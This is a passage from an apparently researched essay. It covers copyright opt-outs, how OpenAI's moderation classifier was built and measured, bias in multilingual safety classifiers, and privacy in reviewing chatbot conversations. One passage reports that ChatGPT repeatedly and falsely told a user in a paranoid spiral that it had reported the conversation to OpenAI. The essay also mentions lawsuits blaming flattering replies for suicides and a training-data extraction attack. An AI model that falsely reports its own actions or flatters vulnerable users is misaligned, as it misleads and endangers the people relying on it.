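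In November 2025, Munich's regional court ruled on copying in trained models and their output. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models contained the lyrics in retrievable form, and that this was itself copying. It found that the mining exception could cover copies OpenAI made to prepare its training data, but not memorised lyrics, because storing a whole text is more than extracting information about it. It also held OpenAI, not the user who typed the prompt, responsible for the output. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

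A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken a different view of models in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, holding that an image generator which does not store the pictures it learned from is not an infringing copy of them. The facts differed as well as the law, since GEMA could show that its lyrics were reproduced in the output.

The EU's AI Act builds on the opt-out. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have needed a policy for respecting reservations under Article 4. They must also publish a summary of their training content, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic released the summaries discussed earlier. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

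The Commission's template for these summaries requires a developer to describe its public datasets, licensed data, scraped data, user data and synthetic data. For scraped text, the developer must name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took, with a lower requirement for small companies. It must also describe how it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content. The template covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so it applies to safety data too. Developers don't have to list individual works, so the pirate story's author could learn that a developer had scraped a large forum, but not whether it kept the story.

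Since January 2026, California law has also required developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

### How robots.txt works

The usual way to opt out is a small text file called robots.txt at the top level of a website. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed the system in 1994, mainly to stop crawlers from overloading servers. A site that wants to keep OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, away from its stories could write:

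```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /stories/
```

A compliant crawler first downloads the site's robots.txt file, finds the lines that match its name and skips the listed pages. A crawler that ignores the file can still download those pages. The official internet standard, published in 2022, states that these rules are not a form of access control. A site can restrict access by requiring a login or refusing connections from crawlers, and some hosting services now provide such barriers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. This blocking works only if the server recognises the crawler.

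In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had illegally circumvented its robots.txt files. Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed that claim in December 2025 and compared such a file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. In the EU, a robots.txt file can have legal force because it may count as a reservation of rights under Article 4 of the copyright directive. Developers that signed the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised to obey robots.txt.

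The system also gives many writers no choice, because the owner of a site controls its robots.txt file. The pirate story's author cannot opt out on a forum that somebody else runs, and a forum can sell access to posts whose authors would object. The forum's file also does not protect copies of the story on other sites. A site that blocks GPTBot but not Common Crawl's crawler may still end up in OpenAI's training data, and blocking either one does not delete what it collected earlier.

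Another weakness of robots.txt is that it sorts crawlers by name, not by what developers do with the text. It gives an author no way to let a company use a story to teach a classifier the difference between fiction and a threat, but not to teach a chatbot to write pirate stories.

### How many sites have opted out

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of opt-outs, though it is now dated. It audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. One sample contained the largest suppliers and another randomly chosen domains. The researchers used archived pages to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024.

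Restrictions rose sharply from the middle of 2023, after OpenAI published instructions for blocking GPTBot. Within a year, robots.txt files barred crawlers from about 5% of all tokens in C4, and from 28% of those from the most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. A site's terms often contradicted its robots.txt file, so even a developer that wanted to respect the owner's wishes could struggle to work out what they were.

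These opt-outs did not remove any text from C4, which dates from 2019. The percentages measure how much text a law-abiding developer would lose by collecting the same pages again. The opt-outs therefore favour companies that copied websites before the owners objected.

In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt files on their university's websites and tracked how 130 self-identified bots responded over 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. Site owners therefore cannot assume that crawlers will follow robots.txt, though the study does not show that the crawlers which collect training text behave equally badly.

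Respecting opt-outs may not weaken models much. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters with and without pages whose owners had opted out by January 2025. The models had almost the same general knowledge, but excluding major publishers made them worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine. Larger models might lose more because they can absorb more rare facts.

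Opt-outs could also make the safety problem harder. If newspapers and carefully moderated forums block crawlers while abusive sites do not, the remaining text will contain a larger share of abuse. *Consent in Crisis* found that restrictions varied by type of site, but it did not measure toxicity, so this effect remains plausible but unconfirmed.

### Whether safety training is a special case

A developer can argue that copying text for safety training deserves more freedom than copying it for a commercial chatbot. A classifier needs examples of threats to learn to recognise them, the score it produces does not substitute for the copied work, and the public benefits if the chatbot becomes less abusive. A rights holder can reply that a good purpose does not remove the need for permission, just as a hospital must pay a pharmacy for medicine.

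In American law, fair use allows copyrighted work to be used for some purposes without permission, so the rights holder's reply is wrong as a general statement. One of the closest precedents concerns Turnitin, a service that stores students' essays to detect plagiarism. Four high-school students sued its owner, and in 2009 a federal appeals court held that the archive was fair use because the company used the essays for comparison and not for what they expressed. A harmful-content classifier uses a threatening passage in a similar way.

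In a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025, the US Copyright Office gave the example of a language model trained on posts, articles and books for use in content moderation, and said that this use had a different purpose from the originals. The report does not bind judges. Its example also concerns a model deployed for moderation, so it helps a company defend its classifier more than its chatbot.

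*Ross* makes it harder to defend copying as necessary. Earlier courts had allowed software companies to copy programs to make compatible products, because they had no other way to learn how the programs worked. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) reports that the trial judge noted Ross had no such need for the headnotes. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million court opinions that were free to use. The appeals court wrote, in a line Brinsa quotes, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

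A developer would have to explain why it needed the particular text it copied. It could often instead pay labellers to write threats, use out-of-copyright books, generate examples with another model or license published stories. Invented examples may miss new slang and coded insults, so there is a decent case for copying real forum posts. The case for copying a recent bestselling thriller is weaker, unless the developer can show that its classifier keeps mistaking modern fiction for real threats and that no licensed fiction would fix this.

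Market harm could also count against the developer, even though a classifier does not compete with novels. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the trial judge in *Ross* wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". On that reasoning, a publisher that could have sold its stories as safety data has lost a sale. By Brinsa's account, the appeals court relied on the narrower ground that Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. The trial judge's broader argument would be most dangerous for a developer that copied another company's labelled collection of abusive text, since people already pay for such collections.

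A safety purpose would excuse only the copies that serve it. If a developer trains a classifier on the pirate story and also uses the story in pretraining, the developer needs a separate defence for the second copy, which helps the chatbot write fiction. Alsup's ruling on the pirated library suggests that a lawful later use does not automatically excuse how a company acquired a text.

The developer's argument is weaker under European law. Article 4 and its opt-out apply whether the mining serves safety or profit. A company's safety team cannot use Article 3 simply by calling itself a research organisation, though a university studying toxic language might qualify. The directive also defines mining as automated analysis, which does not easily cover a labeller in Nairobi reading a story. A developer might answer that labelling is one step in an automated process, but it would still have to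 justify keeping the story in a classifier's training set years later.

None of the court rulings described here decides whether copying for safety training should be treated differently. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* concerned the training of general-purpose language models, *Ross* concerned legal search, and the Munich case concerned memorised lyrics. For now, a developer that trains a classifier on an unlicensed story has a reasonable but untested defence in the United States, but little protection in the EU if the rights holder has opted out properly.

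## Building a harmful-content classifier from labelled text

Harmful-content classifiers, whether they filter scraped text or check a chatbot's messages, learn from text that people have already labelled. The best-documented example is the moderation system that Markov and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2022. OpenAI has since replaced that model, so its scores don't apply to the current one, but the company still builds its classifier in much the same way.

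### Categories and severity levels

OpenAI's labellers sorted text into five top-level categories, and three of these had severity levels.

| Category | Harmful levels, most severe first | Permitted level |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Involves minors; depicts acts that could be illegal in real life; other erotic text | Medical text, sex education and other non-erotic text |
| Hate | Threatens a group or calls for violence against it; spreads derogatory stereotypes or supports hateful statements | Neutral mentions of a group; hate speech quoted for commentary |
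| Violence | Extremely graphic violence; threats or support for violence | Neutral depictions in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic descriptions or support (no levels) | None listed |
| Harassment | Text that could torment or annoy real people, or encourage others to do so (no levels) | None listed |

The finished model gave every text eight scores between 0 and 1. Five were for the categories, and the other three were for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate, and extremely graphic violence. A text could score highly on several of these, as a threat to kill all members of an ethnic group probably would.

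The choice of taxonomy strongly affects how well a classifier scores. OpenAI's model detected hate better than the Perspective API on a test set labelled with OpenAI's taxonomy. Perspective did better on comments labelled by Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective, even though OpenAI had trained its model on some of Jigsaw's other comments.

### The first examples

Harmful text was rare in OpenAI users' prompts. In one sample, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included threatening hate. OpenAI therefore began with public text, including academic collections and Common Crawl pages that its own annotators labelled.

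Public collections had little on self-harm or extremely graphic violence, so the researchers had GPT-3 write examples, using a prompt template with randomly chosen details. In one version, they asked for an online forum post about self-harm, narrated by a friend, with some errors and the word "camera" in it. They also told GPT-3 not to use the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier would not simply learn to look for that phrase. The researchers labelled the results and used them to build the first version of the model and to train annotators.

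Public text was a poor substitute for production data. Academic datasets mostly contained short passages from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's customers sent much longer prompts, often with worked examples. OpenAI needed people to label some of that production data, which it said it used with customers' consent.

### Choosing what people label

Active learning means using the current model to choose which items are most worth labelling next. OpenAI first had the current model score a large random sample of production data. It then selected items for labelling in three ways at once:

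- at random, so that part of the training set still resembled ordinary use;
- at random from items that scored above a threshold, which were likely to be harmful;
- from items that scored closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

OpenAI combined the three selections. To limit how much any one type of item could dominate, it grouped items by their metadata and weighted each group by the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another got only 10 times the weight. Labellers then judged the selected items, and OpenAI retrained the model and repeated the process.

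To compare active learning with random selection, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds with each method. In each round, the model scored 500,000 production items and the researchers chose about 2,000 for labelling. After three rounds, the model trained with active learning was better in every category. The table gives the share of selected items that received each label.

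| Label | Random selection | Active learning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 times |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 times |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 times |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 times |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 times |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 times |
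| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 times |
| Any harmful label | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 times |

At these rates, a developer who wanted 1,000 hateful examples would need people to label about 588,000 randomly chosen items (1,000 ÷ 0.0017), or about 32,000 chosen by active learning (1,000 ÷ 0.0309).

The first figure is rough. If the percentages describe the roughly 6,000 items each method selected, the random sample contained only about ten hateful items and two threatening ones. There is clearly an advantage in the rarest categories, but its size is uncertain.

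### What active learning does to a labeller's day

Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by removing harmless items from the queue, so a larger share of what remains is disturbing. If a labeller reads 200 items a day, about seven would be harmful in some way with random selection, compared with about 81 with active learning, including 51 with sexual content. Extremely graphic violence would appear eight or nine times a day and sexual content involving minors about five times a day, instead of once every two days each.

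Active learning can still reduce the total amount of harmful text that people read. A labeller reading 200 items a day would need about 2,900 working days to find 1,000 hateful examples with random selection, and 160 with active learning. The work would involve reading about 20,000 harmful items of all kinds with random selection and 13,000 with active learning. Total exposure would fall by about a third, but it would be concentrated in far less time or among far fewer people. If a developer kept its labelling budget the same and used active learning to collect more examples, people would read twelve times as much harmful text as with random selection.

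OpenAI's vendors could have reduced the concentration of harmful text each labeller read by adding harmless items or rotating staff. Markov and colleagues said that labellers had access to mental health support and could opt out. They published the mix of selected items, but not how vendors divided those items among labellers.

In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) studied the same trade-off using two collections of Wikipedia comments and tweets. To avoid exposing anyone to new abuse, they hid existing labels and revealed each one only when the model selected that text. Their main model needed between 170 and 300 labels to reach 90% of its performance with all 20,000. In one test where 5% of the comments were abusive, training on at most 2,000 selected labels gave better results than training on the full set.

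In that test, active learning exposed labellers to less abuse than labelling all 20,000 comments would have, since 1,000 of those were abusive. But it may have exposed them to more than a small random sample would. Random selection needed 320 to 370 labels to reach the same 90% mark, compared with active learning's 220, and a random sample of that size would contain fewer than 20 abusive comments. Active learning pulled the mix towards half abusive. If even a fifth of its 220 comments were abusive, labellers would have read more than twice as much abuse as in the random sample.

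Kirk and colleagues measured the burden on labellers by the number of items they viewed, so a harmless comment counted the same as a vicious one. They acknowledge that items that are hard for the model to classify may also be slower, harder or more harmful for people to judge. Most of the abuse in their collections was explicit, so the reduction in burden might be smaller for subtler material.

Google has since taken the method further in advertising. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) had a language model label ads as harmful or harmless, then sent experts pairs of similar ads that the model had labelled differently. The larger of two models agreed with experts 55–65% better when trained on 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples than when trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. The smaller model did about equally well with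 either set.

The share of harmful ads rose from about 5% to 40%, but their number fell from roughly 5,000 to fewer than 300, even counting the examples kept for testing. Part of the gain probably came from better labels, since experts agreed with each other far more than with crowd workers. The ads, which included clickbait, were also much less distressing to read than graphic violence.

### When the classifier learns the wrong words

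Early versions of OpenAI's model confidently scored the phrase "black women" as hateful. A model can make this mistake even if nobody labelled the phrase itself as hateful. If most training examples that mention a group are abusive, the model learns to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse.

The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, and the model learned to treat the phrase by itself as hate. The model also gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets.

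To check whether the model was reacting to the right words, the researchers deleted words from a training example until its score dropped below 0.8, then looked at what remained. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. They judged about 97% of the remaining fragments to be truly unsafe, so the model was usually reacting to the right words. Some of the other fragments contained irrelevant punctuation. The test also showed that misspelled or spaced-out words led the model to make mistakes.

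OpenAI then added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, made from templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a real group or an object in the blank. The example was hateful with "Latino" as the subject and safe with "black blanket", so the model had to detect an insult and a group together rather than either one alone.

The researchers measured the effect using AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged text that is harmful, and recall is the share of harmful text that the classifier flags. As with the scrape filters, moving the threshold usually improves one and worsens the other, so AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall.

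For example, suppose a classifier ranks five texts from most to least suspicious, and two of them are hateful. If those two rank first and third, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the second, for an average of 0.83. If they rank fourth and fifth, the average is 0.33. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random ranking scores roughly the share of the test set that is harmful. A score of 0.55 therefore does not mean that the classifier is right 55% of the time.

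The next table gives AUPRC on production data for models trained on three sets of examples. The first contained about 90,000 public texts, the second added the 69,000 synthetic ones, and the third also added 60,000 labelled items from production.

| Label | Public text | With synthetic examples | With production data too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
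| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Synthetic examples considerably improved the model's score on hate but made it worse at detecting extremely graphic violence. Labelled production data improved the model in every category and accounted for nearly all the progress on self-harm.

The researchers also tried to make public text more useful with domain adversarial training. This method adds a second network that measures how differently the model represents public and production text, and trains the model to reduce that difference. It needs production data, but the data can be unlabelled. With only public labels, the method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. That was still well below the 0.621 the model reached with labelled production data, which the method raised only to 0.632.

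The researchers used GPT-3 to generate twice as many examples as they had in their labelled training set. They labelled each example according to what they had asked for, harmful or not, without checking the text itself. Adding these examples made the classifier worse, probably because many of the labels were wrong. Earlier studies had found such synthetic data useful, but mostly when there were few real labels to begin with.

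The curated templates did not completely remove the bias against named groups. Markov and colleagues reported that the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score, and that "her" could raise its sexual score. Much of their data came from a US-centred context, and they designed the taxonomy to fit it. For example, they judged which sexual acts "could be illegal" mainly by American law. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English, and they had not rigorously tested the model in those languages.

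### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the current model, which accepts images as well as text and has 13 categories, including new ones for advice on illegal acts. OpenAI still combines production data, active learning, expert labels and targeted synthetic examples. The document gives AUPRC scores on public text, which can be compared with those of the 2022 model.

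| Label | 2022 model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Threatening hate | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |

This comparison is approximate because, although OpenAI points to the same public collection for both models, some category definitions have changed and the labels may have changed with them. Scores for violence and harassment improved greatly, but the score for hate did not. OpenAI also warns that bias against some groups may remain, and its only figures for reducing that bias are the old ones, 0.417 and 0.551.

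Independent tests suggest that this bias is common. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, two from Google and one each from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. One test changed only the group named in a sentence, from a majority to a minority. Most minority group names raised the hate score, and "gay" had an especially strong effect. OpenAI's service was the least biased in this test. In another test, half of the 400 texts about Jewish people were harmless, but Google's Text Moderation service flagged 385 of them.

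The services also missed a lot of hate that contained no obvious slur or insult. The audit ran from March to August 2024, just before OpenAI released its current model, so it cannot show whether that model fixed these problems.

OpenAI reports in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that the current model improved in 98% of the 40 languages in an internal test, and by 42% overall. Its score in Telugu was 6.4 times higher than before, partly because the earlier model was so poor, and this does not show that the new one is good at Telugu. More usefully, the company says that Spanish, German, Chinese and several other languages now score higher than English did with the previous model.

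Other developers translate English examples. *CultureGuard* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes adapting an English safety collection into eight other languages, for a total of 386,661 examples, citing the high cost of collecting labelled examples that fit each culture. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents NVIDIA's newer classifier, which covers 12 languages and can also apply a written policy. NVIDIA staff labelled English examples, which the company then translated. It also generated synthetic examples of harms for which real ones were scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write.

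Translating labelled English text means fewer people have to read abuse in each new language. It also carries over the judgements of whoever labelled the English text, and it can miss insults that have no English equivalent. Singh and colleagues warn that their model may block some communities too often while missing harm in less common dialects and languages.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available systems in 11 languages, using sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The hateful sentences contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The harmless ones superficially resembled hate, for instance because they quoted it to object to it. The table shows the errors of two recent classifiers, Qwen3Guard (the 8-billion-parameter version) and PolyGuard.

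| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

PolyGuard missed less hate largely because it flagged more sentences, both hateful and harmless. To account for this, Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a classifier scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one. Random guessing would score 50%. PolyGuard reached 87% in English but only 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi, even though its developers had trained it on both languages. On a comparable measure, individual native speakers scored between 86% and 99% on the same sentences in these three languages.

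A larger model did not solve the problem either. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard was much better than the 0.6-billion-parameter version in nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi.

These error rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because the harmless sentences were deliberately difficult. The two classifiers were also built to judge requests to a chatbot, not to detect hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells a competing kind of safety system. However, the gap between languages is harder to explain in these ways, because the test used the same kinds of sentences in every language.

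African languages show a similar gap. For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) paid native speakers to label prompts in ten languages, using a taxonomy designed for African contexts. Nearly half of the specialised safety classifiers had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 53.1% or less. Guessing would have scored nearly as well, because about half the prompts were safe. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), another test in African languages, calls English results a "deceptive ceiling" because of this gap.

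Azime and colleagues used their labelled examples to train small classifiers that competed with models up to 30 times larger. This suggests that a modest amount of local labelling can make up for a large difference in model size. The examples were partly artificial, because an AI model wrote the prompts in English and Google's software translated them before native speakers corrected the translations.

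Many languages lack even a benchmark for testing a classifier. *SEA-Guard* (2026) presents a classifier for eight languages used in Southeast Asia but leaves out Khmer and Lao because its developers found no benchmark for them. OpenAI says its current model is 70% better than the old one in low-resource languages such as Khmer, but outsiders have little way to check this claim.

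## Using people's conversations and personal data for safety training

OpenAI's 2022 classifier could barely detect self-harm until the company trained it on messages from its own customers, which is a good argument for using real conversations in safety training. They are also among the most private records a company can hold, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts they may have mentioned to nobody else. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have a setting that stops ordinary training on a user's chats, but staff may still read a chat that a safety system flags.

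### From the chat window to the training set

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother Daniel has stopped taking his schizophrenia medication and threatened to kill her. She wants to know what to do.

A chatbot company logs a user's message, usually with her account details and the rest of the conversation. This exposes what she wrote to anyone who can get into the company's systems, legally or not. Deleting the chat may not protect her. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, an obligation that lasted until September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

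A classifier will probably score her message highly for violence, even though she is the one in danger. If the score is high enough, a reviewer may open the conversation to check whether she has broken the rules. She therefore loses some privacy through a false alarm, even if nothing else happens.

To find training examples, Markov and colleagues took a random sample of production data and masked possible personal identifiers before scoring it. Masking software mostly looks for details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. If a user named Daniel mentioned his diagnosis, the software would probably remove his name but leave the diagnosis, and perhaps the fact that he teaches chemistry at the only school on a small island.

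In 2024, researchers led by Niloofar Mireshghallah studied real conversations with ChatGPT and found identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. They also found mentions of sexual preferences and drug habits, which software would miss if it looked only for identifiers.

The next step is to select messages for labelling. With active learning, a labeller is much more likely to see the message about Daniel than a request for a soup recipe. The labeller may also need the surrounding conversation to see that the woman is reporting a threat and not making one, but the added context reveals more about her.

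Developers can reuse a user's labelled message for years. If the user later deletes their account, the developers may be unable to find the message in the training set, because masking has removed the link between the message and the user.

Training a chatbot on people's messages is a greater privacy risk than training a classifier on them, because a chatbot can repeat text it has memorised. Markov and colleagues considered the risk of leaks from their classifier extremely low because it produces only scores. In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr got ChatGPT to recite training data by asking it to repeat one word forever. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained memorised personal details.

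### Who reads the conversations

OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media. Leaked documents showed the contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and stop presenting itself as human. This is partly safety work, since several lawsuits blame an overly flattering model for users' suicides.

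The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. One person who works with the chats doubted that users would imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing them. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Labellers have also made privacy complaints about software that tracks their work.

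A different OpenAI team reads conversations that may be dangerous. In August 2025 OpenAI described it as "a small team" that reviewed chats in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and that could ban accounts. The company said it might report imminent threats to the police, but was not reporting cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews users' conversations. Classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists flag an account or conversation. Trained reviewers then look at the exchange, the messages around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It says that reviewers have limited access to user information and work on secure systems,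 and that users can appeal against bans.

Reviewers may also assess possible self-harm by teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), parents may receive an alert after the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, but they cannot read the teenager's chats.

*Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, an investigation published by the journalism non-profit Pulitzer Center, describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. One former reader, Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

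More than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to OpenAI figures reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. Spending five minutes on each of a million users would take more than 2,000 full-time reviewers about 83,000 hours a week. A small team can read only a fraction of these chats, so the automated system largely determines whom the team can help.

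Even when reviewers read a chat in time, they may not know what to do about it. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person who would carry out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. Staff had considered alerting the police but decided that the chats did not show an imminent threat. But many users were angry to learn that OpenAI might report them at all (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). A lower threshold for review might catch more dangerous people, but it would also expose more people like Daniel's sister.

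### What real conversations reveal

Real conversations are most useful for finding harms that developers did not expect. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report republished by Khaleej Times, describes how OpenAI missed the scale of disturbing conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not yet begun to search for self-harm or psychological distress.

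Detecting harm in a conversation protects the user only if it leads to action. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

Some harms are visible only over a long conversation. Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral while talking to ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had worked on the 2022 classifier, analysed the full exchange of about a million words. He found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI. A labeller who saw one of these messages alone could easily have believed it.

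Protecting users can also create new sensitive data. OpenAI now gives ChatGPT "safety summaries", short notes about warning signs in earlier messages. OpenAI reported that in its tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of these notes about vulnerable people probably contain mistakes.

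A company can use models to review chats, which spares many users from having a stranger read theirs. OpenAI has used AI judges on millions of conversations, and the judges found some problems that users did not seem to notice. However, the judges quote evidence from the conversations, so private passages can still reach staff.

Users can also choose to report a bad conversation, which makes their consent much clearer. But companies have to make reporting worthwhile. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reporting harmful replies through OpenAI's EU form.

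### What users agree to

In 2022 Markov and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had obtained consent from every customer whose data trained its moderation models, and that customers could opt out. Many of OpenAI's customers at the time were developers who had built its models into their own products. These developers could have consented without their users agreeing, or even knowing, that their text would be used for training.

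Since March 2023, OpenAI has trained on developers' data only if they opt in. Business accounts for the main chatbots generally have similar protection, but personal accounts do not. The table shows the main terms for adults' personal accounts at the start of 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | On by default | User chooses, but the switch is preset to on | On by default |
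| How to opt out | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Turn off "Help improve Claude" | Turn off "Keep Activity" |
| How long the company keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | Up to 5 years if used for training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | 18 months by default; up to 72 hours with activity off |
| Longer retention | For security or legal reasons | Up to 2 years for flagged chats and 7 years for their safety scores | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
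| Use for safety after opting out | Monitoring and human review continue | Flagged chats can still be used for safety training | Safety checks continue, sometimes with human reviewers |

According to OpenAI's help pages, staff and contractors may view chats to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Opting out should therefore prevent the Project Lily contractors, but not the safety team, from seeing later conversations. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* makes the same distinction between training and monitoring. Pressing a feedback button can also make a conversation available for training despite the opt-out.

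Anthropic has the clearest exception, which lets it use flagged chats for safety research and to improve its detection of harmful content, whatever the user's setting. OpenAI lets users opt out of model training but separately reserves the right to use their content to keep its services safe. It is less clear which rule applies when OpenAI trains a safety classifier.

Such an exception makes sense because people who planned to misuse a chatbot could otherwise opt out of training first, and developers would lose some of their most useful examples. But it would also cover chats flagged by mistake. Daniel's sister could opt out and still have her message used for training because a classifier misidentified her as the person making the threat.

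Meta has given users less choice. In 2025 it let Europeans object to training on their public posts and their chats with Meta AI, but gave most Americans no such option.

### Consent and legitimate interest in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. Consent is one such ground, and it must be specific, informed and freely given through a clear action. The EU's top court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, so a training setting that is on by default probably is not either.

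OpenAI instead relies mainly on legitimate interest, which allows a company to use personal data without consent if it passes a three-part test. The company must have a real and lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue it, and people's own interests and rights must not outweigh that interest. People can object to this use.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applied this test to AI models in an opinion of December 2024. It accepted that legitimate interest could justify training, but only after a case-by-case assessment. It said regulators should ask whether people could reasonably expect the use, and whether the company could have achieved its aim with less personal data.

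A safety classifier should easily pass the first part of the test. The self-harm results from OpenAI's 2022 classifier help with the second, because they are unusually direct evidence that the company needed real messages at the time. A developer with today's better synthetic data would have to show that need again. The third part is harder to pass, especially if users do not expect anyone to read their chats.

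Telling users clearly that contractors may read their conversations would help. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that the EU's top court has put this duty on the company that collects the data. In September 2025, the court ruled on an EU body that had sent a consultancy coded comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. It held that the body should have told them about the consultancy, even if the consultancy could not identify them. By the same logic, hiding usernames from contractors does not excuse OpenAI from telling users about the contractors.

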